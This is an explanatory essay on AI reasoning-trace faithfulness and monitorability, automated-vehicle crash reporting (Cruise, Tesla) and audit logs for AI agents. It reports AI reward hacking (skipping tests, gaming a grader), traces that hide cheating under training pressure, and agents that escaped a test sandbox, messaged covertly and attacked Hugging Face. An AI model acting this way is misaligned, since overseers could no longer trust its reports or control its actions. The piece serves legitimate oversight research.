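Suppose researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question about kidney disease, and it answers B. They ask again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is C. The model now answers C, and its trace gives a medical argument for C without mentioning the professor. Each sentence of that argument may be true, but it leaves out the reason the answer changed.

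A single change of answer after a hint could be due to chance, since models sometimes answer differently when asked the same question twice. Suppose researchers add a hint to 100 questions, and the model switches to the suggested answer on 40 of them. The trace mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, which gives a faithfulness rate of 25 percent. If the model also switches to that answer on 4 of the 100 questions when asked again without a hint, about 4 of the 40 changes probably had nothing to do with the hint. The corrected rate is 10 out of 36, or 28 percent.

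Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this method with six kinds of hint, including a user's stated opinion and an answer placed in the question's metadata. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its trace mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are now far behind the best, but the study showed that a fluent trace could routinely leave out what had decided the answer.

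The test may make traces look worse than they are in other settings. It counts only whether a trace mentions a hint that the researchers planted, and copying a professor's answer takes almost no reasoning. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model would also leave out the main steps of a long calculation.

### Results for the 2026 models

OpenAI now uses a broader set of tests, from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025). Some insert a hint or make another controlled change, as Anthropic did. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and check whether the trace shows which steps the model took. A third group checks whether a reader can use the trace to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model's code cheats on its tests.

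The reader in these tests is another AI model. Its score is the share of real cases it detects, multiplied by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a hint changed 100 answers and left another 100 unchanged. A reader that correctly identifies 60 of the changed answers and 90 of the unchanged ones scores 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. A reader that flagged every trace would identify all the changed answers but none of the unchanged ones, so it would score zero.

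GPT-6 Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol for most trace lengths, mainly because it wrote shorter traces, which often left out or weakened the evidence the reader needed, and more often wrote little or nothing. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

On two tests it did not. One test added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave what looked like an independent reason, much as in the kidney example. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a patient who read only the answer might learn more about what had influenced it than someone who read only the trace.

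The test results also depend on how well the AI reader judges the traces. In some coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, Astra's short traces scored worse mainly because of where the reader set the threshold between innocent and suspicious. Astra's wording also contributed a little, because Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint.

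The UK institute could generally understand Astra's raw traces, but found that they were more compressed than those of earlier models and contained more unclear phrases. When it instructed the models to write their traces in particular ways, Astra complied in 93 percent of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 percent. If a model can write its reasoning in almost any form on request and still get the answer right, the trace is weaker evidence of how it reached that answer.

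OpenAI's score and Anthropic's percentages measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether traces in general have become more or less faithful since 2025. The comparison between Astra and its predecessor is more reliable because OpenAI gave both models the same tests and had no commercial reason to make its new product look worse.

### When the task is too hard to do without writing

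Defenders of traces argue that hint tests concentrate on the wrong cases. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything, but it has to write when a problem takes more steps than its layers can perform. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, explains that in an ordinary model, a result from an upper layer can get back to the lower layers only through a token the model has written. A sufficiently long calculation therefore has to pass through the text.

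METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this with hints that took work to decode. When a model could not use the hint without writing out the steps, the trace almost always showed them. The longer traces in OpenAI's tests fit this pattern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text.

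An agent that spends hours on a complicated project would struggle to plan anything elaborate without writing some of it down, which is a strong reason to read its traces. Traces help a loan applicant much less. A current model could easily rank a CV or refuse a loan without any trace, so the text beside such a decision may do little except justify it. Rerunning the application with a different postcode would better test whether the model used the postcode.

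Fewer tasks now require a trace, too. The UK institute tested how well models solve competition maths problems without writing any working, and rated each problem's difficulty by how long it takes a person. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded half the time on problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra did so on problems that take 30.9 minutes. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high, because its training data could have included some of the problems. Even a figure of 15 minutes would be about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model.

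### How traces exposed a fault in training

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) describes the clearest case of a developer using traces to correct a system. OpenAI was training a model to write software, and rewarded it when its code passed a set of tests. The model found two ways to get the reward without solving the problem. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or raise an exception that made the testing software skip them. Both methods worked in every training environment, and the model began trying them in most tasks.

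A second model read the traces and flagged the cheating, which the first model often described plainly. The second model caught 95 percent of these cases when it could read the traces, compared with 60 percent when it saw only the first model's actions. GPT-4o could do this monitoring even though it was weaker than the models it checked. OpenAI repaired the testing software and restarted the training run, so neither trick earned a reward any longer.

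The company changed its practice here, and the system changed too, because the restarted model could no longer learn those two tricks. The model may still have cheated in other ways, since Baker and colleagues also describe methods such as writing an empty function that satisfies a weak test. The correction was quick because the people who received the information controlled the training run, whereas a customer who found the same sentence in a summary could only have complained.

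### Why punishing bad traces makes them less informative

Once a company can detect cheating in a trace, the obvious next step is to penalise the model for it during training. The model can then avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by continuing to cheat without writing about it.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 if its trace mentions cheating. The task is hard, so an honest attempt passes only 20 percent of the time.

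| What the model does | Average reward from tests | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training strengthens whatever earns the most points, which here is silent cheating. The model doesn't need to plan any deception for this to happen.

Baker and colleagues ran a real version of this experiment. Light pressure on the traces produced models that were more capable and cheated less. Under stronger pressure, models still cheated a good deal, but their traces stopped showing the intention to cheat. The researchers recommended that developers avoid strong pressure, even though avoiding it means tolerating traces that look bad and models that misbehave more in the short run. A company that showed raw traces to customers would find this advice hard to follow, which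 supports OpenAI's reason for hiding them.

Training may be able to make traces more informative without penalizing their content. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when its trace carries more information about its eventual output, so the method doesn't need a monitor to approve the trace's content. They tested it on three models whose traces they had deliberately degraded, including one previously trained against a monitor. All three models' traces became easier to monitor.

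This is promising, but a reader can predict an answer perfectly from a trace that doesn't explain it. In the kidney question, a reader could predict C from a trace that gives reasons for C and concludes with C, but never mentions the professor. Developers would therefore need to run hint tests on models trained this way before treating their traces as faithful.

### Did GPT-6 Astra's design hide its reasoning?

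The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, that a new technique had improved the model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, runs some of the model's layers more than once before it writes each token. If a model has 100 layers and runs 40 of them twice, it does 140 layers of computation per token while storing only 100. This lets developers get more capability from a smaller model, which also relies less on writing out its reasoning.

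Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny that Astra used the technique. He replied that its depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model that could do little in one step. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026). In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) likewise questions whether looping has much to do with hidden traces.

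The report was right that Astra does more of its reasoning outside readable text than the previous model. All language models do some, but OpenAI's tests and the UK institute's maths results both show an increase. The cause is less certain. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was "quite confident" architecture did not explain why Astra had become better at controlling the form of its traces, but it did not say whether architecture explains Astra's ability to work without them.

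OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing a trace. So does lower perplexity, or more accurate text prediction, in the first stage of training. Later reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its trace, as can training on text that other models wrote. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

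Recurrent depth therefore probably contributed to the change in Astra, but is unlikely to be the only cause. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without a reasoning trace. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, which developers have strong reasons to keep reducing, so a company could avoid looped layers and still end up with traces that reveal little.

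OpenAI was "fairly confident" that it had put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning traces in training. If so, the traces became less informative for some reason other than the best-known mistake, punishing bad traces.

### Promises to keep reasoning readable

The nearest thing to an industry agreement is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They called readable traces a fragile opportunity for safety and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect the traces. The advice came from individual researchers and did not commit any company to giving up a design that made traces less readable.

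Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if The Information was right, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". That is a fair description of an informal norm, but OpenAI does not appear to have broken a written promise. Other critics worried less about Astra than that rivals might copy the technique and take it further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on traces to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face in July.

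OpenAI promised in the Astra system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but the card doesn't give the limit. It also allows an exception if OpenAI finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, and it allows monitoring that doesn't use traces. Reading a model's internal activations instead might work better. But an outsider could not use this wording to show that OpenAI had broken its promise.

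The company disclosed the problem prominently on the day it released the model. It also extended automatic monitoring, which covers the model's actions as well as its traces, to all outside use of Astra with tools. It justified releasing Astra despite the problem by citing its own tests, in which the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. Those tests have a weakness, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Apollo found frequent references to being evaluated in Astra's traces.

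In Europe, some of this disclosure is no longer entirely up to the company. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the 2025 paper asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models, and that under the EU's code of practice developers file such reports with the European AI Office. Filing a report doesn't oblige a developer to keep traces readable. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in capability must not make systems less scrutable, which would require a much stronger rule.

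Banning particular architectures would be a poor version of that rule, since better pretraining can have the same effect. A developer could instead commit to a limit on what a model can do without a trace, or to a minimum score on a fixed set of hint tests, and publish both figures with every release. Draganover asks all the leading developers to publish how their models' ability to work without a trace changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has already done. Outside testers would need the raw traces to check the minimum score. They could check the limit without the traces by requiring an immediate answer, but only if the developer let them switch the trace off, and OpenAI has no plans to offer customers that setting.

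## Crash data from automated vehicles: Cruise and Tesla

Carmakers decide who can read most of the data their vehicles record in a crash, much as OpenAI decides who can read its models' raw reasoning traces. Nearly all new American cars have an event data recorder, which typically stores speed, braking and accelerator position for the five seconds before impact. But federal law says these data belong to the car's owner, and it requires the manufacturer to make a tool for reading them commercially available.

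A car that can steer itself records much more. It may keep camera video, the objects its software detected, the path it planned and any warnings it gave the driver. The car stores some of this data on its computers and sends some to the manufacturer over the mobile network. No federal law gives the owner the same right to this data. Police officers and injured people usually have to ask the manufacturer for it or get a court order, and either way they depend on the company to say what it has.

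### What companies have to report

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes. The current rules, set out in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. They apply to about 106 named companies and cover two kinds of technology. "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human supervises. An automated driving system, such as the one in Cruise's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in some conditions.

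A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| None of these, but a vehicle needs towing | No report | Report within 5 days |
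| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

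A company files a form and a written narrative and keeps the underlying data. The form includes a field on what data are available, and NHTSA can ask for more if it investigates.

Until 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and update the report after ten. NHTSA says in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that this deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, although the agency often began its own follow-up several days later. It also says that most companies contact it directly after a notable crash. Cruise did so in 2023, but its conduct shows that a prompt call is a poor substitute for a complete report.

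### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath. According to Cruise, the software classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

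The taxi sent Cruise a three-second clip immediately and a 14-second clip three minutes later. The longer clip showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the dragging. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, became available only after Cruise retrieved the car and began copying its data. It was ready at 2:14 a.m., but employees received no notification until 6:28, when the rest of the data had finished processing.

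Cruise (2024) later published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It found that more than 100 employees had been told of the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Executives had spent the night trying to correct news reports that blamed the taxi for the first collision. They planned to play the full video at the briefings and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging aloud.

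| Audience | What Cruise provided | When the audience learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video on 3 October, with a discussion of it | 3 October |
| NHTSA | A video call with technical faults on the morning of 3 October, then a copy of the full video that afternoon | The copy showed it on 3 October; no written report mentioned it until 3 November |
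| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A meeting on 3 October with connection problems, and a copy of the full video on 13 October | From another government agency |
| The press | A 21-second clip that stopped just before the taxi hit the woman | From other sources, since Cruise never told reporters |

Cruise's written reports are the hardest part to excuse. The form called for a description of events before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise sent the agency the full video on 3 October, then filed a report the same day that did not mention the dragging. The ten-day report also omitted it; nobody had told the paralegal who filed it to add anything.

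Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. That conclusion calls for caution. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The lawyers also did not interview any regulators. They could not be certain which video Cruise had shown the DMV, because the company had a detailed record of the crash but no equivalent record of its briefing.

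Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that does include intent. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024) describes the charge as providing a false record to NHTSA with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Companies sometimes accept such terms to avoid a trial, but the admission is hard to reconcile with an innocent failure to speak up.

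### The penalties and the recall

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, and Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. The fines were small compared with the loss of that service: $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 to settle the criminal charge and $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission. NHTSA also required Cruise to report regularly on its mileage, traffic violations and software updates. When Cruise reviewed its older crash reports, it found four more that lacked necessary details, all about low-speed crashes without serious injuries.

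Losing its permit did Cruise far more damage than a $2 million fine. Cruise never resumed driverless rides, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The cost of the business and the competition also influenced that decision, but a company deciding whether to be candid with a regulator would have more reason to fear losing its permit than being fined.

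On 7 November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the car might try to pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed still. Cruise fixed this with an over-the-air update. This is one of the few cases so far in which a change to the system itself can be traced to the record of a particular crash.

Cruise could easily have missed the fault without that record. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total before the crash, so further ordinary test driving would probably not have revealed the problem.

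Cruise learned from the data what to fix, but regulators probably made it fix the problem sooner. By midday on 3 October, engineers had charted the taxi's movement and staff had asked whether to ground the fleet, but senior executives refused. The recall came five weeks later, after the DMV had suspended the permit and NHTSA had opened an investigation, partly because of two crash reports that Cruise had filed under the standing order. Few passengers benefited from the fix, though. According to NHTSA, the update went to the supervised test fleet and the driverless cars never returned to service.

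### Tesla and the data it said it did not have

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV whose owners were standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla and settled separately with McGee.

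The plaintiffs wanted the data that Autopilot had recorded in the last seconds before the crash, including the camera video. These data would show what the software had detected and how it had responded. Tesla said it did not have them. The plaintiffs also said that police had taken the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre in 2019, where a technician told them its data were corrupted.

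The plaintiffs then hired a forensic expert to examine a chip from the car. Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where it is, so the contents stay on the chip until new data overwrites them. The expert copied the chip's memory and found the crash data. He also found evidence that the car had sent the data to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla searched again and acknowledged that the file had been on its servers all along. It said it had made an honest mistake and denied hiding anything.

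Both sides used the data at trial. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected obstacles ahead but had not braked in time or given McGee an adequate warning. They also argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on such a road. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the automatic speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. It said no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

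On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla argued that a pre-trial agreement limited punitive damages to three times its share of the losses, which would have reduced its total from $243 million to about $170 million. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and left the full award in place. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

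No one can say how much the recovered data contributed to the verdict. The jury also had McGee's testimony and Tesla's advertising of Autopilot, and an accusation of hiding evidence can sway a jury more than the evidence itself. But without the chip, the jury would have known much less about what Autopilot had detected when judging how it performed. No public evidence links the verdict to a change in Autopilot.

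### Who could obtain the record

Both cars made a good record of the crash, and the consequences depended on who could obtain it. The DMV could stop Cruise from operating if it was not satisfied with the company's answers, so it had the full video within 11 days of the crash. The Benavides family had no such power over Tesla. A court could order the company to hand over its data, but such an order is of little use if the company says, mistakenly or otherwise, that it has none. The family needed several years and an expert to get the data, and they were lucky that nobody had overwritten the chip.

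Obtaining a record, however, helps only if someone compares it with what the company has written. NHTSA had the full video the day after the Cruise crash, yet Cruise still filed a ten-day report that contradicted the video.

If the standing order had existed in 2019, Tesla would have had to report the Key Largo crash and state what data were available. Companies cannot claim confidentiality for that field, so the family could have learned within weeks what Tesla said it had. A false entry would also have exposed Tesla to federal penalties. But the order would not have entitled the family to the data, and if Tesla sincerely believed it had none, its report would have contained the same mistake.

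### Have the reports made vehicles safer?

NHTSA says the crash reports have helped it find defects. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it says that reports on Level 2 systems have informed "numerous" investigations. The best-known recall of such a system came in December 2023, when Tesla updated Autopilot in about two million cars to give drivers more warnings to pay attention. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot crashes since 2021, using the reports as one of several sources. A few months after the recall, it opened another inquiry because updated cars were still crashing, which suggested that the changes might not have been enough.

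A more recent example is Avride, which tests automated cars in Texas. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that NHTSA began investigating in May 2026, after identifying 16 crashes. In August, Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles because it could change lanes without leaving enough room for other traffic. Avride is on the standing order's list of companies, so the reports may well have alerted the agency, but the published account does not confirm this.

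These cases suggest that reporting can lead to repairs. They do not show how many crashes reporting has prevented, because the order covered all the main companies at once, leaving no comparable group that did not have to report. NHTSA now expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates, and assumes that an analyst will need only about 15 minutes for each of three-quarters of them.

### The companies' objections

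The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers, wants to end reporting for Level 2 systems. It argues that about half of new models now offer them, so the order will soon cover most new cars. It also says NHTSA has underestimated the cost, because companies must examine every crash they hear about to decide whether to report it.

NHTSA estimates that the reports cost the whole industry about $2.4 million a year. The Alliance points out that carmakers already send the agency around 18,000 claims and notices a year under an older rule. If they had to spend as long on each of these as on a full report, which NHTSA estimates costs about $253, that would add roughly $4.5 million a year, a modest sum for an industry that sells about 16 million vehicles a year in the United States. The number of crashes to screen may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher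 to make cost a strong objection.

The Alliance has a stronger argument when it says that the figures mislead people who use them to compare companies. The reports don't include how far each company's cars have driven, so a large fleet will look more dangerous than a small one. NHTSA agrees that the reports are an early warning and cannot support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, but it declined to add mileage because of the extra work for companies. That refusal is hard to understand in the case of robotaxis, since an operator knows exactly how far its fleet has travelled.

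Even with mileage data, differences in how companies learn of crashes would still distort comparisons. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes over the same distance. One company's cars alert it after every crash, while the other's alert it only when an air bag deploys, which happens in 40 of the 100. If the second company hears about 10 more from customers and the police, it reports 50 crashes and appears twice as safe as its rival. When NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in 2024, it found that Tesla's cars mostly alerted the company to crashes that set off air bags or similar devices. Air bags deploy in only about 18 percent of crashes that police record.

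This rewards a company for knowing less about its own crashes. The Alliance's proposal to drop Level 2 reporting would end the unfair comparison, but it would also remove the crash information. A minimum standard for detecting and recording crashes would be better, because companies would then start from similar data. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports supports keeping mandatory reports and calls them essential to NHTSA's safety work.

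A company can ask NHTSA to keep only three things confidential: the version of its software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. A reader would learn what the car did from the narrative. During 2025, Tesla had the narratives of its robotaxi crashes blacked out in the public data, while Waymo left its own public. Waymo's choice suggests that a company can describe a crash without revealing much of commercial value.

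NHTSA also rejected requests for independent checks, including one for tamper-evident logs. It said that verification would delay reports and that it already compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints. But verification would delay a report only if it happened before the company filed. NHTSA could instead require companies to preserve the raw data for every reported crash. It could later compare a random sample with the narratives, which in Cruise's case would have meant watching a 45-second video.

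## Logs of AI agents: the OpenAI incident of July 2026

An AI agent can send emails, edit files, spend money and hand part of its task to other agents, so its log has to cover many more kinds of action than a car's. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's computers recorded most of what the agents did, but the company says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

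### What a usable log contains

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five conditions a log must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on what an agent did. The log must show the agent's actions, their context and who was responsible for them. It must also contain enough information to check the actions against a rule, and the auditor must know that nobody has altered it.

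Suppose the bank in the loan example uses an agent to email its customers, and one customer receives another's account details. A log entry showing that the agent queried the customer database is of little use if it omits the query and the data returned. Nian and colleagues therefore measure coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, separately from fidelity, the share of necessary details recorded in each entry. If the log contains 98 of the agent's 100 queries but only two of the four necessary details for each, coverage is 98 percent and fidelity is 50 percent.

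Context matters because a filter may have blocked the agent's original email before an employee approved a reworded version. If the log holds only the final email, an attempt to get round the filter looks like ordinary correspondence. Responsibility can be just as hard to trace if the bank's agent passed the job to a second agent, which used another company's software to send the email. A log that names only the second agent doesn't show who started the process.

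Now suppose the bank has a rule that an employee must approve every loan offer before the agent sends it. The log records the time, customer and amount of each offer, but it has no field for approval. An auditor who looks up a $35,000 offer sent at 10:09 can't tell whether the agent followed the rule. The same is true of every other offer in the log, and more entries in this format would not help her. If the bank adds the approving employee's name but not the time of approval, she still can't tell whether the employee approved the offer before the agent sent it.

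Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied. They say this is "not a deep result", but it means the bank has to settle its rules before it designs the log, because it can't go back and record an approval it never captured.

### How a hash chain reveals a changed entry

The linked codes in a tamper-evident log usually come from a hash function, which turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length. A hash chain computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 bits long. A toy version with two-digit fingerprints works on the same principle:

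fingerprint = last two digits of (7 × previous fingerprint + amount in thousands of dollars)

Suppose the agent offers loans of $8,000, $35,000 and $12,000, and the chain starts from 0. The first fingerprint is 7 × 0 + 8, or 08. The second is 7 × 8 + 35, or 91. The third is 49, the last two digits of 7 × 91 + 12 = 649. Later, someone changes the second amount to $15,000 to hide an offer that was too large.

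| Entry | Fingerprint in the log | Fingerprint the auditor computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Offer of $8,000 | 08 | 08 |
| 2. Offer of $35,000, altered to $15,000 | 91 | 71 |
| 3. Offer of $12,000 | 49 | 09 |

The auditor can see that the log has changed from the second entry onwards. The toy formula is easy to cheat, because an offer of $135,000 would also produce 91. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to make finding such a substitute infeasible.

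A hash chain alone doesn't protect against someone who controls the whole log. That person can alter the second entry and recompute the fingerprints from there on, so that the log shows 08, 71 and 09 and is still consistent. Deleting the last entry also leaves a valid chain. The bank can detect both changes by sending the latest fingerprint to an outsider every night, because the outsider's copy would still be 49 and wouldn't match the altered log. It can also have the entries digitally signed with a key that the person editing the log doesn't have.

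None of this detects an amount that was wrong when the system recorded it, or an offer that the system never recorded at all.

Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels: none, a log that only allows additions, a hash chain, and digital signatures. Only two of the existing approaches they reviewed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

### What good logging costs

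The protection adds too little delay to justify leaving it out. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that checks each of an agent's actions before it happens and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive actions, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 percent of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay adds less than 1 percent to the response time.

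Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks its testers prepared and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless actions. The perfect score against attacks is limited evidence of how well Aegis would work in real use, because the testers chose the attacks and real attackers would adapt. Aegis records which agent acted but not the full chain of people and agents behind it, so it only partly meets the condition on responsibility. The measured delay doesn't account for the space needed to store the logs or the time people would spend reading them.

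The paper's other measurements are less direct. A scanning program found 617 security problems in six well-known open-source agent projects and rated 44 percent of them critical. Nian and colleagues argue that insecure software is unlikely to produce a trustworthy log. Their argument is reasonable, but the scan did not examine the logs, and only 134 of the findings received the program's highest confidence rating.

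They also cite a method for working out which agent did what after a log has disappeared. It puts a hidden statistical pattern into the text each agent writes, so that someone with the key can later tell the agents apart. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed between 82 and 87 percent of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, its success rate fell to between 21 and 25 percent, compared with at most about 4 percent for rival methods. The method can show which agent wrote a passage, but not whether an employee approved the action. Nian and colleagues accept that it can't replace a proper log.

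### What the EU will require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, also only for logs under their control.

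The Act specifies log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The developer of a credit-scoring system has to judge which events are relevant, and could probably satisfy Article 12 with a log that had no field for an employee's approval. None of the three articles requires the log to be tamper-evident.

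Six months is also a short time in a legal dispute. CK, the Austrian customer who was refused a €10 phone contract, won her first court victory more than five years before the Court of Justice ruled. A lender that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted them long before that ruling, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed these duties to December 2027 for credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Even without the delay, the duties would not have applied to OpenAI's agents in July, because the Act doesn't list hacking tests as a high-risk use and generally exempts research and testing before a product's release.

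### What OpenAI recorded and when anyone noticed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which each agent has to exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face.

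The test itself helped cause the attack. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat the automatic grader, and their joint effort led to the attack.

OpenAI had a transcript of each agent's run, including its actions and its raw reasoning trace. The agents' messages were also on OpenAI's own systems. The warning signs in these records began weeks before the attack:

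| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| From May | Agents in training use unsanctioned message boards |
| 26 June | A model gains administrator access to an internal OpenAI system, for the first time according to the company |
| 8 July | Agents taking the hacking tests set up their main message board |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
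| 13–19 July | Agents compromise more of OpenAI's own infrastructure |
| 20 July | OpenAI makes the copy of the message board that METR later studied |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident |

California later sued OpenAI over the attack. In its complaint, the California Department of Justice alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. It is unclear which of the earlier events OpenAI knew about at the time and which it found only later, in its records. Either way, a better log would have made little difference, but an alarm for unusual traffic could have given OpenAI about two days to stop the agents before the main attack. Within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages.

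Many of the agents' traces show that they expected the grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The agents tried to fool the grader, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not set up any such check.

OpenAI was probably not unusual in how it supervised its tests. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), organisations such as METR have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

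### Six days on site

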